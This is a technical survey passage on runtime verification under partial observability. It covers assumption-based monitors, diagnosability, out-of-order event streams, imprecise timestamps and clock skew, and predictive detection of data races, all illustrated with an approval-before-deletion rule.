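The missing event must be an *approve*, so the verdict is "satisfied". It cannot be a *delete*, because the model starts in "locked", or *other*, because the service would then have refused the *delete* that followed. The belief state is the set of pairs that fit both the model and the observations.

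### Four verdicts

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, describe the system by a set of variables, their possible initial values and a relation between current and next values. Fairness conditions can require that something happens infinitely often. The monitor observes only some of the variables, and each observation is a formula. With two variables p and q, the observation "p" doesn't give the value of q, and "true" records only that the system took a step. A gap of three events is represented by three "true" observations, so the monitor needs to know the length of the gap.

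Let L be the set of infinite runs of the model that agree with all observations so far. If L is empty, the verdict is *out of model*. Otherwise, as with compatible traces, the verdict is *satisfied* if every run in L satisfies the property, *violated* if every run violates it, and *unknown* if only some runs satisfy it.

Because "satisfied" and "violated" now depend on the assumption, either can still change to "out of model" if a later observation contradicts the model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* proves that this is the only way these two verdicts can change without a reset. It also proves that a stricter assumption can turn "unknown" into a definite verdict, or a definite verdict into "out of model", but never "satisfied" into "violated".

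### Computing with sets of states

A model with 40 Boolean variables can have about a trillion states, far too many to list. Cimatti and colleagues therefore represent a set of states by a Boolean formula, which they store as a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges the repeated parts of the formula. A formula consisting of one variable can stand for half a trillion states. The algorithm has four steps:

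1. Combine the model with an automaton for the property, and separately with one for its negation. Discard every state from which no fair infinite run continues.
2. For each combination, keep the set of states it could be in. Call these sets B⁺ for the property and B⁻ for its negation.
3. After each observation, compute the successors of all states in each set and keep those that match the observation.
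4. Determine the verdict from which sets are empty:

| | B⁻ not empty | B⁻ empty |
|---|---|---|
| B⁺ not empty | unknown | satisfied |
| B⁺ empty | violated | out of model |

The size of the model and the formula bounds the memory and the time per observation, however long the trace becomes. This bound can be high because a decision diagram may be very large if its variables are poorly ordered.

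### Judging a property again from a later position

Once a monitor has reported a violation, it normally repeats that verdict forever, even after operators have repaired the damage. A reset makes the monitor evaluate the property from the current position onwards while keeping what it has inferred about the system. Suppose the property is "p never occurs" and the assumption is "p occurs at most once". The monitor reports "violated" at the first p. After a reset it reports "satisfied", because the assumption rules out another p. A monitor restarted from scratch would have lost the record of the first p and would report "unknown".

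The reset takes little extra computation. B⁺ and B⁻ cover the possible histories and differ in whether the future makes the property true, so their union keeps the history without committing to either outcome. The monitor moves this union one step forward and splits it again by whether the property holds from the new position. Under the deletion rule, resetting before each new job would require a fresh approval but keep the monitor's inferences about the storage service.

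In *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues study monitors that evaluate the property again at every position in the trace. This suits a rule such as "the robot is not too close to any object", where operators want an alarm at each position that violates it. Their method can also predict how many steps remain before the nearest violation.

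### Assumptions that already contain the answer

The deletion example has a serious flaw. If the service enables *delete* only after an *approve*, every run of the model satisfies the rule, so the monitor outputs "satisfied" before it receives any events and can never output "violated". If it observes an unapproved *delete* with no gap before it, the verdict changes to "out of model". If the original trace is *delete*, *delete* and the first event is missing, the verdict stays "satisfied" even though the system broke the rule.

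With the circular assumption, the deletion monitor checks only whether the system follows its model. *NuRV* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019), a paper about a monitoring tool, describes how to build such a check deliberately. The user monitors the trivial property "true", so the only possible verdicts are "satisfied" and "out of model". The deletion monitor gives the same verdicts.

Engineers can find this problem before the run by model checking the property against the assumption alone. If the property holds on every run the assumption allows, the assumption is useless for finding violations. An auditor who doubts the service's approval check needs a model in which that check can fail. With that model, the monitor again returns "unknown" for the record "gap of one event, *delete*".

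Assumptions about other parts of the system can still determine whether the trace satisfies the rule. Suppose every trace starts with a log-in, which the record shows as *other*. The missing first event must then be the log-in, so no approval preceded the *delete* and the verdict is "violated". This assumption is not circular, because the model allows both runs that satisfy the rule and runs that violate it.

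A monitor gives the verdict "out of model" only when no run of the model fits the observations, so an error in the model goes unnoticed as long as one run still fits. The more events are missing, the easier it is for some run to fit.

### Experiments with NuRV

Cimatti and colleagues tested NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv, on 55 common LTL patterns under the assumption that a condition s becomes true at most twice in a run. The assumption made eight patterns monitorable that normally have no definite verdicts on some or all traces. One was G(p → F s), which requires an s at or after every p. Normally no finite trace can decide it, but under the assumption, any p after the second period of s has ended is a definite violation.

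On 500 random traces of 50 states, 15 of the 55 monitors reached some verdicts earlier with the assumption than without it, but only five did so on more than 50 traces. Both the assumption and the traces were artificial, so these results are weak evidence of how often a realistic model would help.

The second test used a model of an assembly line. Each bottle receives one ingredient at position 0 and another at position 1, and must contain both at position 2. A hidden fault makes the filling fail. In a trace generated by the model checker, the fault occurred at state 4. The monitor with the model reported a violation at state 6, while the bottle was at position 0. The monitor without the model reported it at state 10, after the bottle had reached position 2. The earlier verdict would leave time to remove the bottle before the line wastes another ingredient on it.

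NuRV can also export a monitor as ordinary program code. Cimatti and colleagues generated monitors for all 55 patterns in 0.467 seconds. Another tool, RV-Monitor, took 78.6 seconds for 37 patterns and produced no monitors for the other 18. On a trace of ten million states, NuRV's Java monitors took about 0.25 seconds each, while RV-Monitor's took from 0.5 to more than 6 seconds. The only assumption in this comparison was that no two of the six variables are true at once, so it does not show how NuRV performs with a large model.

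### Whether a hidden fault will come to light

An "unknown" verdict may disappear as more observations arrive, or it may last forever. Engineers can often use the model to tell which, with a test from fault diagnosis. A system is *diagnosable* with delay D if, whenever a hidden fault occurs, the observations up to D steps later prove that it occurred.

Bollig gives several small examples, which carry over to a storage service whose approval check can fail without leaving a record. Suppose that the log contains only normal entries as long as the check works. The answer then depends on what follows a failure:

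| Log after the failure | Diagnosable? |
|---|---|
| One normal entry, then only warnings | Yes, with a delay of two steps |
| Normal entries forever | No |
| Any finite number of normal entries, then only warnings | Every failure comes to light, but no fixed delay is enough |

The test looks for two runs that an observer cannot tell apart. The system fails to be diagnosable with delay D exactly when one run contains a fault, another has no fault up to D steps after it, and both have produced the same observations up to that point. A search through two copies of the model can find such a pair:

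1. Remove all states from which no infinite run continues, and start both copies in an initial state.
2. Move the copies together, allowing only pairs of steps that produce the same observation.
3. Let the first copy have a fault at any point, and count the steps after it. Never let the second copy have one.
4. If the count can reach D, the two runs are a counterexample. If it cannot, the system is diagnosable with delay D.

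For a model with n states, the search covers at most n²(D + 2) combinations, since the counter is either inactive or between 0 and D. The search takes polynomial time, whereas a monitor that precomputes all its belief states may need exponentially many states.

Diagnosability also lets an observer rule out past faults. Bollig proves that, for a single observer, a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when the observer of a fault-free run can always be certain that no fault had occurred by the point D steps earlier. All these guarantees depend on the model, so a kind of fault that the model omits may never be detected.

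### Models with numbers

Binary decision diagrams work only for variables with finitely many values. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to integers and real numbers. In its example, a heater raises the temperature of a water tank by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100. When the heater is off, the temperature falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step, down to zero. A permanent fault can turn the heater off. The monitor receives the temperature and the "on" commands, but not the state of the heater or the fault.

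The rule requires the temperature to eventually reach 100 after every "on" command. No finite trace can prove a violation without the model, since the temperature might still rise later. With the model, the readings 0, 20, 10 prove a violation if an "on" command accompanies the first. The temperature rose, so the heater was on, and then it fell, so the heater had gone off, which only a fault can cause. Because the fault is permanent, the temperature will never reach 100. If the rule instead requires the temperature to reach 100 within seven steps, a temperature below 40 after four steps proves a violation, since the remaining three steps can add at most 60 degrees.

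These inferences require much more computation than those for Boolean models. After each observation, the algorithm must eliminate the old values from the formula and check whether any infinite run remains, sometimes by calling a full model checker. The formulas can also grow without limit. The fastest version took 0.9 seconds to check both heater rules on three observations. Cimatti and colleagues suggest using the method where observations are infrequent, as with planetary explorers.

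*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) also uses formulas, but for monitors that turn streams of inputs into streams of results. If such a monitor adds up the readings 3, missing and 4, it stores the total as 7 + x, where x is the missing reading. If the sensor's range is 1 to 5, the total is between 8 and 12, so it is certainly within a limit of 15. If a second total is 9 + x, it exceeds the first by exactly 2. A monitor that stored only the ranges 8 to 12 and 10 to 14 could conclude only that the difference is between −2 and 6.

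For several domains, including Booleans and linear algebra, Kallwies and colleagues found ways to simplify the growing formulas so that memory use stays constant and the monitor still reaches all the same conclusions. For example, if later results depend on two missing readings only through their sum, one variable can replace both. They tried a prototype on car-emission tests and heart-rate monitoring.

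### Inferring hidden events from their timing

A monitor can infer a hidden event from the time between two visible ones. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* expresses assumptions about the system as timed automata. Each observation consists of a formula, a time interval and a number of occurrences, so the monitor can handle a gap described as "any number of events between times 8 and 11" without knowing its exact length. Because clocks can have infinitely many values, the monitor works with zones, which are sets of clock values defined by inequalities.

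One experiment simulated a conveyor belt on which a task takes 8 to 10 time units, or 7 to 9 after a permanent hidden fault. A task shorter than 8 units proves the fault, but one of 8 to 9 units is possible with or without it. The monitor received the time of each event only as a window two units wide, but it could combine observations. If the first task starts at time 1 and there is no fault, the earliest possible times are 9 for the end of that task, 11 for the start of the next, and 19 for the end of the second task. If the window for the second ending closes at 18, a fault must have occurred, even though neither task proves it alone.

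In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs with a fault, the monitor detected the fault after two observations. The slowest detection took 77 observations. The simulation followed the same timed automaton that the monitor used, so the experiment did not test what happens when the system deviates from that model.

A second experiment measured how much earlier verdicts arrive. Ten events followed each other at intervals of 50 to 100 time units, and the last had to occur within 675 units of the first. The monitor reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 runs when it assumed the interval limits, compared with 33 when it did not.

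Computing time depended mainly on the model. On a sequence of 100 events that included two stretches of 20 hidden events, the monitor took an average of 25 microseconds per observation and at most 116. With 5,000 consecutive hidden events, the maximum rose only to 32 milliseconds. But in a scheduling example where jobs compete for two resources, the number of locations in the automaton grew from 14 for two jobs to 14,336 for nine, and the longest response time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds.

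### Filling the time between samples

The earlier bound based on a maximum rate of change is a simple model of what a physical system can do between two samples. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) uses richer models, called bounding models, in which the limits on the rates can depend on the system's current mode. The system may change modes between samples without any sign in the log.

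Their main example is two vehicles that drive close together and report their positions every 10 seconds. The monitor has to determine whether they touched. Suppose both vehicles can be treated as points, always drive at 7.5 to 8.5 metres per second, and each cover 80 metres between two reports. Halfway through, the front vehicle may be up to 2.5 metres behind the position it would have at constant speed, and the rear vehicle up to 2.5 metres ahead. If they were 6 metres apart at both reports, they stayed at least 1 metre apart. If they were 4 metres apart at both reports, they may have touched.

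The paper's bounding model adds a second mode, in which the front vehicle drives faster once the distance falls below 4 metres. For a log with samples at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, the monitor ruled out contact in the first 10 seconds but not in the next 10.

The model must allow everything the real system can do, but it may allow more. If the monitor raises no alarm, the vehicles certainly did not touch. An alarm means only that some run of the model fits the samples and leads to contact, so it corresponds to "unknown" rather than "violated". The monitor outputs such a run for engineers to examine.

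Most of the bounding models in the experiments allow unsafe runs, so they do not assume the property being checked. They can also be fairly loose, because each new sample corrects the accumulated error. The general problem is undecidable, and both algorithms in the paper may fail to terminate, but any answer they give is correct. The algorithm that computes directly with polyhedra (regions bounded by linear inequalities) finished on most of the benchmarks, though it had more difficulty as the number of variables grew.

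## Late messages, imprecise timestamps and clock skew

The two vehicles in the last example reported their positions at exactly known times. The times in a distributed system's trace are often less reliable, for three different reasons:

- A message arrives late but carries the correct time of its event.
- A timestamp is accurate only to within a known error.
- Two timestamps come from clocks that disagree.

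Suppose an approval service records an *approve* at 10.00 seconds and a storage service records a *delete* at 10.01. If the timestamps are accurate and the *approve* message is late, the monitor can order the events when the message arrives and determine that the deletion was approved. If each timestamp may be off by 0.02 seconds, the *delete* may have come first, and waiting for more messages may not reveal the order.

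### Late messages with correct timestamps

Sorting messages by timestamp before checking them delays verdicts, because the monitor has to hold each message until no earlier one can still arrive, even if the messages it holds already determine the verdict.

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, avoid this delay. Their monitor keeps a timeline that starts as a single gap from zero to infinity. It refines the timeline in three ways:

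1. When a message with timestamp τ arrives, the monitor splits the gap around τ into a gap before it, the point τ and a gap after it.
2. It adds what the message reveals about the event at τ.
3. When it learns that no event is missing from a gap, it removes the gap.

For the deletion rule, the monitor checks at each *delete* whether an *approve* came earlier. If the *delete* message arrives first, the timeline develops as follows:

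| Message | Timeline afterwards | Verdict on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| *delete* at 10.01 | gap, *delete*, gap | unknown |
| *approve* at 10.00 | gap, *approve*, gap, *delete*, gap | satisfied |

The second verdict is final even though three gaps remain, because nothing in them can undo the approval. The verdict covers only this deletion, since the first gap may still hide an earlier, unapproved one. Reporting a violation takes more evidence, because the monitor must first remove every gap before the *delete*.

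The monitor stores a truth value for each part of the formula at each point and gap, and combines these values with Kleene's connectives. Closing a gap therefore never overturns a definite verdict. However, the monitor loses precision on formulas such as p ∨ ¬p, which it leaves unknown while p is unknown, even though the formula is true either way. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, the longer journal version, explains that this loss is accepted because considering all possible extensions of the trace can make monitoring infeasible.

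Both papers also handle data. A "freeze quantifier" stores a value from one event, such as a customer's number, so that the formula can compare it with values in other events. A rule about deletions could use it to require an approval for the same record.

### How the monitor learns that nothing is missing

Each component numbers its actions and includes the number in its messages. If the approval service's seventh action has the timestamp 9.00 and its eighth has 10.00, the service did nothing in between. Other components may have acted in that gap, so for each gap the monitor keeps a set of the components that could still report an event there. It removes the gap when the set is empty.

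An idle component would otherwise keep gaps open indefinitely, so it occasionally sends an "alive" message with the current time and its latest action number. Suppose the *delete* at 10.01 was the storage service's first action, and the approval service then sends an alive message at 10.50 showing that it has not yet acted. The monitor can then remove the gap before 10.01 and report a violation.

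If a message never arrives, the gap in the numbering stays open. Verdicts that depend on the gap remain "unknown" forever, but the monitor can still reach others. For example, if a message from the approval service between 8.00 and 9.00 is lost, the monitor can never prove that a *delete* at 10.01 was unapproved, but it can still confirm an approval that it received.

After a crash, a component restores its action number from permanent storage. If it crashed while saving the number, it adds one to be safe, which may leave a permanent gap but causes no wrong verdict. The monitor can restart with an empty timeline and replay any logged messages, in any order. All of this requires components to report accurately and messages to arrive unaltered.

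*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* reports tests of a prototype on a desktop computer, using artificial logs that each covered 60 seconds. It could keep up with hundreds of events per second for rules with data values, and several thousand for rules without them. The effect of disorder depended on the rule:

- One rule required a bank to report every transaction above $2,000 within three seconds. At 100 events per second, the monitor processed an ordered log in less than a second. With random delays that had a standard deviation of 10 time units, it took about two seconds.
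- Another rule applied to customers who had made such a transaction, and required the bank to report all their transactions in the next six seconds within three seconds each. Its running time rose rapidly with disorder, and memory use reached almost 1 GB.

MonPoly, a tool that requires messages in order, was up to a thousand times faster than the prototype on comparable rules with data, but less than five times faster on rules without data. It also reports some violations later. If p must hold for three seconds and fails immediately, the prototype reports the violation at once, while MonPoly waits for an event more than three seconds later. No messages were lost in these tests, so they don't show how permanent gaps affect the prototype's speed.

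### Timestamps with a known error

The method above assumes exact timestamps. *Distributed monitoring of timed properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that an event with timestamp t occurred between t − ε and t + ε. Events at different components may therefore have occurred in either order if their timestamps differ by at most 2ε. Events at the same component keep their recorded order.

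With ε = 0.02, the *approve* occurred between 9.98 and 10.02, and the *delete* between 9.99 and 10.03. The intervals overlap, so the verdict is "unknown". If one component had recorded both events, or if the *delete* had the timestamp 10.05, the order would be certain and the verdict "satisfied".

A bound on the error is not enough to calculate how likely each order is. If the two errors were independent and every value from −0.02 to 0.02 were equally likely, the probability that the *delete* came first would be 28%.

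Now suppose that approvals expire, so that each *delete* needs an *approve* at most 5 seconds earlier. The true time between the two events can differ from the recorded time by up to 0.04 seconds:

| Recorded time from *approve* to *delete* | Possible true time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | −0.03 to 0.05 s | unknown |
| 3.00 s | 2.96 to 3.04 s | satisfied |
| 4.98 s | 4.94 to 5.02 s | unknown |
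| 5.10 s | 5.06 to 5.14 s | violated |

An ordinary monitor can produce these verdicts by checking two versions of the rule. The strict version requires a recorded time of more than 0.04 and at most 4.96 seconds, so a deletion that passes must have been in time. The lenient version accepts times from −0.04 to 5.04 seconds, so a deletion that fails it must have broken the rule. If a deletion passes only the lenient version, the verdict is "unknown".

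In general, making a rule stricter means shortening any period in which something must happen and lengthening any period in which something is forbidden. For example, if the rule forbids deletions in the first 5 seconds after an approval, the strict version has to forbid them for 5.04 seconds.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* gives an example of a lenient rule for a system that must acknowledge each request within 100 milliseconds and whose clocks differ by less than 1 millisecond. The adjusted formula accepts acknowledgements recorded from just under 1 millisecond before the request to just under 101 milliseconds after it. This prevents false alarms, but an acknowledgement that took 100.5 milliseconds may pass. The paper argues that ordinary clocks are accurate enough for many deadlines, since the Network Time Protocol (NTP) can keep clocks on a local network within a millisecond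 of each other.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014) identify classes of formulas in a metric temporal logic for which existing monitors still allow correct conclusions about the system when timestamps are imprecise. A simple case is "a deletion occurs at some point", whose truth does not depend on any timestamp. Existing monitors can be wrong about the deletion rule, because the recorded order can satisfy it while the true order violates it.

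### How much error a verdict can tolerate

Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, calculate a margin for each verdict. Suppose that a response must follow each request after 10 to 20 time units. If the request occurs at tᵢ and the response at tⱼ, the margin is the distance to the nearer limit:

min(tⱼ − tᵢ − 10, tᵢ + 20 − tⱼ).

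For a request at time 5, a response at 16 has a margin of 1, one at 22 has a margin of 3, and one at 20 has the maximum of 5. A negative margin means the response missed the window. If several responses could satisfy the rule, its margin is the largest of theirs, and if the rule must hold for several requests, its margin is the smallest across those requests. Negating a formula reverses the sign of its margin.

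Silvetti and colleagues prove that changing the timestamps changes the margin by at most the sum of the individual changes. This bound is weak for long traces, since errors of 0.02 seconds in each of 1,000 timestamps add up to 20 seconds. But each distance involves only two timestamps, and taking minima and maxima cannot magnify a change. So if no timestamp is off by more than ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε (0.04 seconds in this example), however long the trace is.

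The theorem also assumes that the order of events stays the same. The original deletion rule has no time limits, so its margin on *approve*, *delete* is infinite, but an error of 0.02 seconds can still reverse the two events and break the rule. The margin only measures how safely a trace meets its time limits, so the monitor has to check separately whether events could have changed places.

### Clocks that disagree

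*Predicate Monitoring in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) gives the example of two drones whose clocks read 5 and 5.2 at the same moment. A monitor that compares the positions both drones recorded at "5" is comparing positions from different moments, so it may miss a violation or report one that never happened.

If nothing limits how far the clocks of different components can disagree, only causal links such as messages can order events at different components. *Partial synchrony* means that the clocks differ by at most a known bound. The order of two events at different components is then known if their timestamps differ by more than the bound, even if no message links them.

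Papers define the clock skew bound ε differently. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) uses it for the largest difference between any two clocks. Henry and colleagues use it for the largest difference between a clock and a reference clock, so two clocks can differ by up to 2ε. If ε is 0.02 seconds, timestamps 0.03 seconds apart establish the order of two events under the first definition but not the second.

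To check all the orders that remain, a monitor can use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Let a and d be the true times of the *approve* and the *delete*. Using the error of 0.02 from before, the conditions are:

|a − 10.00| ≤ 0.02 and |d − 10.01| ≤ 0.02.

The monitor first checks whether d < a is possible. The solver finds a = 10.01 and d = 10.00, so the rule may have been broken. The monitor then checks whether a < d is possible, and the recorded times satisfy it. Both orders are possible, so the verdict is "unknown".

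A message that links the two events, sent at time s and received at time r, adds the condition a < s < r < d. This rules out every solution with d < a, so the verdict is "satisfied". The 2017 paper's model also includes the shortest and longest possible message delays, which can rule out further timings.

Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour developed solver-based monitoring under partial synchrony for LTL. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) extends this to properties with time limits, for transactions that involve several blockchains. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) covers monitors that compute output streams from input streams, and is intended for large industrial systems in which each component has its own clock.

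### How the cost grows with the skew

A larger bound leaves the order of more events open. Suppose two processes exchange no messages and each records k events within a period no longer than the largest possible difference between their clocks. The events of each process keep their order, but any interleaving of the two sequences is possible. The number of interleavings is (2k)!/(k!)²:

| Events per process within the bound | Possible orders |
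|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 252 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 20 | about 138 billion |

If each process records one event per millisecond, increasing the bound from 5 to 20 milliseconds raises the number of orders for one such period from hundreds to more than a hundred billion. A solver does not have to list them all, since one condition can rule out many at once, but the search may still be very large.

*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) describes an alternative to this search, in which monitors replace the exact set of possible behaviours with a larger set that is easier to compute. In many experiments, these monitors were up to a million times faster than the exact solver-based method. As with any set of compatible traces that is too large, definite verdicts remain sound but may become rarer.

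Henry and colleagues avoid using a solver by tracking the possible states of a timed automaton. Each component has its own monitor, and the monitors send each other the events they record. Messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, but none are lost, and those on the same channel arrive in the order they were sent.

These assumptions let each monitor calculate the time up to which its history is complete. Suppose the latest timestamps it has received are 12.00 from the approval service and 11.50 from the storage service. Any later message from the storage service will have a timestamp of at least 11.50, so with ε = 0.02, the monitor already has every event that occurred before 11.48. It computes all the states that the possible times and orders of these events could lead to, and updates this set as more of the history becomes complete.

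Even a complete history may not be enough to determine whether a property was violated. In one example, the property forbids a user account from being logged in on two terminals at once. If a user logs out of one terminal and into another at nearly the same time, the monitor may never be able to determine whether the sessions overlapped.

### Unknown transmission delay

Some components send signals without timestamps, so the monitor knows only when each signal arrived. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the delay between the system and the monitor is substantial, varies and depends on an unknown parameter.

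For example, suppose every signal takes between L and L + 0.2 seconds to arrive, where L is constant but unknown. An *approve* arrives at 12.0 seconds and a *delete* at 17.5. L cancels out when the monitor subtracts one arrival time from the other, so the events were between 5.3 and 5.7 seconds apart. If approvals expire after 5 seconds, the deletion came too late. If the *delete* had arrived at 17.1, the gap would be between 4.9 and 5.3 seconds, and the verdict would be "unknown".

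This depends on all signals sharing the same L. If the delays could differ, each falling between 0 and 3 seconds, the first pair of events could have been 2.5 to 8.5 seconds apart. However, the shared delay does not help with a fixed deadline. Checking whether the *approve* happened before 11.0 requires more information about L.

A missing signal can also be evidence. If a rule requires a *delete* within 5 seconds of the *approve*, the latest acceptable *delete* would arrive by 17.2. If none has arrived by then, the rule is certainly violated.

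Fränzle and colleagues compute such verdicts exactly with zones, the sets of clock values described earlier. This avoids the computationally demanding general methods for timed automata with unknown parameters. They built the monitor on the model checker UPPAAL and report encouraging initial results. In a journal version, they extend the approach to active testing, in which a test program also sends inputs to the system.

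### Which timed rules a monitor can decide

Even with perfect timestamps, no finite trace can decide some rules, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If the grant must come within 5 time units, a monitor can detect every violation by waiting until those 5 units have passed.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a general test for formulas in MTL, which adds time limits to the temporal operators. To apply it, write the formula using only "until", negation and "and", and count the negations above each "until" that has no time limit:

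- If every count is odd, a monitor can detect all violations.
- If every count is even, a monitor can detect all cases in which the formula is satisfied.

The deletion rule is equivalent to ¬(¬approve U delete). Its only "until" is under one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. It cannot detect every satisfying trace, because no finite record can show that a system will never delete anything. The unlimited request rule has one "until" under an odd number of negations, from "every request", and one under an even number, from "eventually", so neither condition applies. With the limit of 5 time units, the second "until" no longer counts.

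The test is easy to apply because it depends only on how the formula is written. Monitorability can be much harder to determine when the specification is a timed automaton. In 2025, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide monitorability for all nondeterministic timed Büchi automata. It is decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata, whose acceptance depends on which states a run visits infinitely often.

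These results assume that the monitor receives every event with its exact time, so the monitor may still be unable to decide a rule that passes the test if the record is imprecise. Suppose approvals expire after 5 seconds and a deletion occurs 5.01 seconds after its approval, which is a violation. If each timestamp may be off by up to 0.02 seconds, the recorded difference is at most 5.05 seconds. The monitor can confirm the violation from the timestamps alone only if the recorded difference exceeds 5.04 seconds.

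## Predicting violations from other orderings of a concurrent execution

Imprecise timestamps make it uncertain what happened. Even when the record of a concurrent program's execution is complete and exact, it may be unclear whether the program could have run its steps in another order that breaks the rule. A concurrent program consists of threads that run side by side, and the operating system may order their turns differently on the next run.

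Suppose one thread grants approvals and another carries out deletions, and nothing makes the second thread wait for approval. A test run produces *approve*, *delete*, so the monitor correctly reports "satisfied" for that run. But the program also allows *delete*, *approve*. Predictive monitoring searches for such alternative orders using the record of a single run. These orders are not compatible traces, since the record shows that they did not occur in that run. A predicted violation therefore reveals a fault in the program even though the recorded run satisfied the property.

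Not every order is possible. Three versions of the program can all produce a run in which the *approve* comes first:

| Version | Approver | Deleter | Can the *delete* come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synchronisation | *approve* | *delete* | Yes |
| Lock | acquire lock, *approve*, release lock | acquire lock, *delete*, release lock | Yes |
| Flag | *approve*, set flag | read flag, *delete* if set | No |

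Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, so the lock keeps the two steps from overlapping but does not determine which goes first. In the flag version, a deleter that ran first would find the flag unset and delete nothing.

### Correct reorderings

Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan (2020), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Data Race Prediction*, call a trace t* a *correct reordering* of the recorded trace t if it meets four conditions:

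- Every event in t* also occurs in t.
- Each thread performs the same events in the same order as in t, though it may stop earlier.
- No two threads hold the same lock at once.
- Every read in t* sees the same write as in t.

In the lock version, the deleter's three events can come first. In the flag version, the *delete* cannot move ahead of the *approve*, because the deleter's read would then return the flag's initial value instead of the value the approver wrote.

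These conditions guarantee that any program that can produce t can also produce t*. What a thread does next depends on its code and the values it has read so far. From the beginning of t* onward, each read gets its value from the same write as in t, and that write stores the same value because the thread that performed it had also read the same values. Each thread therefore takes the same steps as in t. The guarantee holds for any program that can produce t, so the monitor does not need the program's code to rule out a false alarm.

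The argument assumes that the threads behave deterministically, that all of them see memory operations in one common order, and that the record contains every lock operation and every access to shared memory. Although the program would behave the same if a read got the same value from a different write, the definition conservatively excludes this case because race detectors typically don't log values.

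Most prediction research concerns data races. Two accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write, form a *predictable race* if some correct reordering reaches a point where each access is the next step of its thread.

### Vector clocks

The method with the lowest overhead uses the happened-before relation and treats the release of a lock as sending a message and the next acquisition of that lock as receiving it. Each thread keeps a *vector clock*, a list with one counter per thread. It adds one to its own counter at every event. When it acquires a lock, it also raises each counter to at least the value recorded at the lock's last release. Event e happened before event f exactly when no counter in e's clock exceeds the corresponding counter in f's.

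Without synchronisation, the *approve* has the clock (1, 0) and the *delete* has (0, 1). Neither happened before the other, so the monitor predicts the violation. In the lock version, the *approve* has (2, 0) and the approver's release has (3, 0). The deleter's acquisition then gets (3, 1) and the *delete* gets (3, 2). It now appears that the *approve* must come before the *delete*, so the monitor misses the violation.

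Race detectors that work this way need only linear time, but only the first race they report is guaranteed to be real, as Ang and Mathur point out in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (2023). Later reports may be false because reversing the accesses in an earlier race may change the value a later read returns.

### Searching all reorderings with a solver

Huang, Meredith and Roșu (2014), in *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction*, turn the search into a constraint problem. Each event gets a variable for its position in the new order. For the lock version, let a and d be the positions of the *approve* and the *delete*, let p₁ and r₁ be the approver's acquisition and release, and let p₂ and r₂ be the deleter's. The conditions are:

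p₁ < a < r₁, p₂ < d < r₂, and either r₁ < p₂ or r₂ < p₁.

The monitor adds the constraint d < a, which represents the violation, and runs a solver to find values that satisfy all the constraints. One solution puts the deleter's events at positions 1 to 3 and the approver's at 4 to 6. In the flag version, the flag's write at position w must precede its read at position q, so a < w < q < d. This contradicts d < a, so the solver finds no solution.

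The method relies on a *maximal causal model*, which contains every trace that could be produced by all programs capable of producing the record. No method that uses only the record can find more violations without risking false alarms. Huang, Meredith and Roșu enlarge the model by also recording the program's branches. A read then needs to return its recorded value only if a later branch might depend on it. For example, if the deleter reads a counter only to print it, a reordering is allowed to change the counter's value.

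Solving these constraints can take a very long time. According to Mathur and colleagues, every method before 2020 that found all predictable races took exponential time in the worst case. Tools therefore split long traces into windows and miss any race whose two accesses fall in different windows.

### Weaker orders

Another way to find more races is to keep the efficient approach but drop some of happened-before's constraints. The *causally-precedes* relation of Smaragdakis and colleagues orders two critical sections, the periods when a thread holds a lock, only if they contain conflicting accesses or events that the relation already orders. The critical sections in the lock version share no data, so the relation leaves the *approve* and the *delete* unordered. The original algorithm could handle only bounded windows of a trace. *Online Set-Based Dynamic Analysis for Sound Predictive Race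 Detection* (Roemer and Bond, 2019) introduced an analysis that covers the whole trace and finds races that the windowed one could not.

*Optimal Prediction of Synchronization-Preserving Races* (Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan, 2020) instead considers correct reorderings in which the critical sections on each lock keep their original order, but some may be absent because a thread stopped early. This is enough to predict the violation in the lock version, since the deleter can acquire the lock and delete before the approver has started.

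Every trace with a happened-before race also has a synchronisation-preserving race, but some traces have only the latter, according to *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (2026). An algorithm can find synchronisation-preserving races in one linear-time pass, but any such algorithm needs memory proportional to the trace length in the worst case. It also misses races that appear only when two critical sections swap order and both remain in the trace. *Optimistic Prediction of Synchronization-Reversal Data Races* (2024) targets these races.

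### Rules about several events

A program without data races can still perform its steps in a harmful order. Ang and Mathur give an example based on the Java project antlrworks. The method "play" adds an entry to a list and then sets a counter, while "reset" empties the list and sets the counter to zero. Each step is safe on its own, but if "reset" runs between the two steps of "play", the list ends up empty but the counter is not zero.

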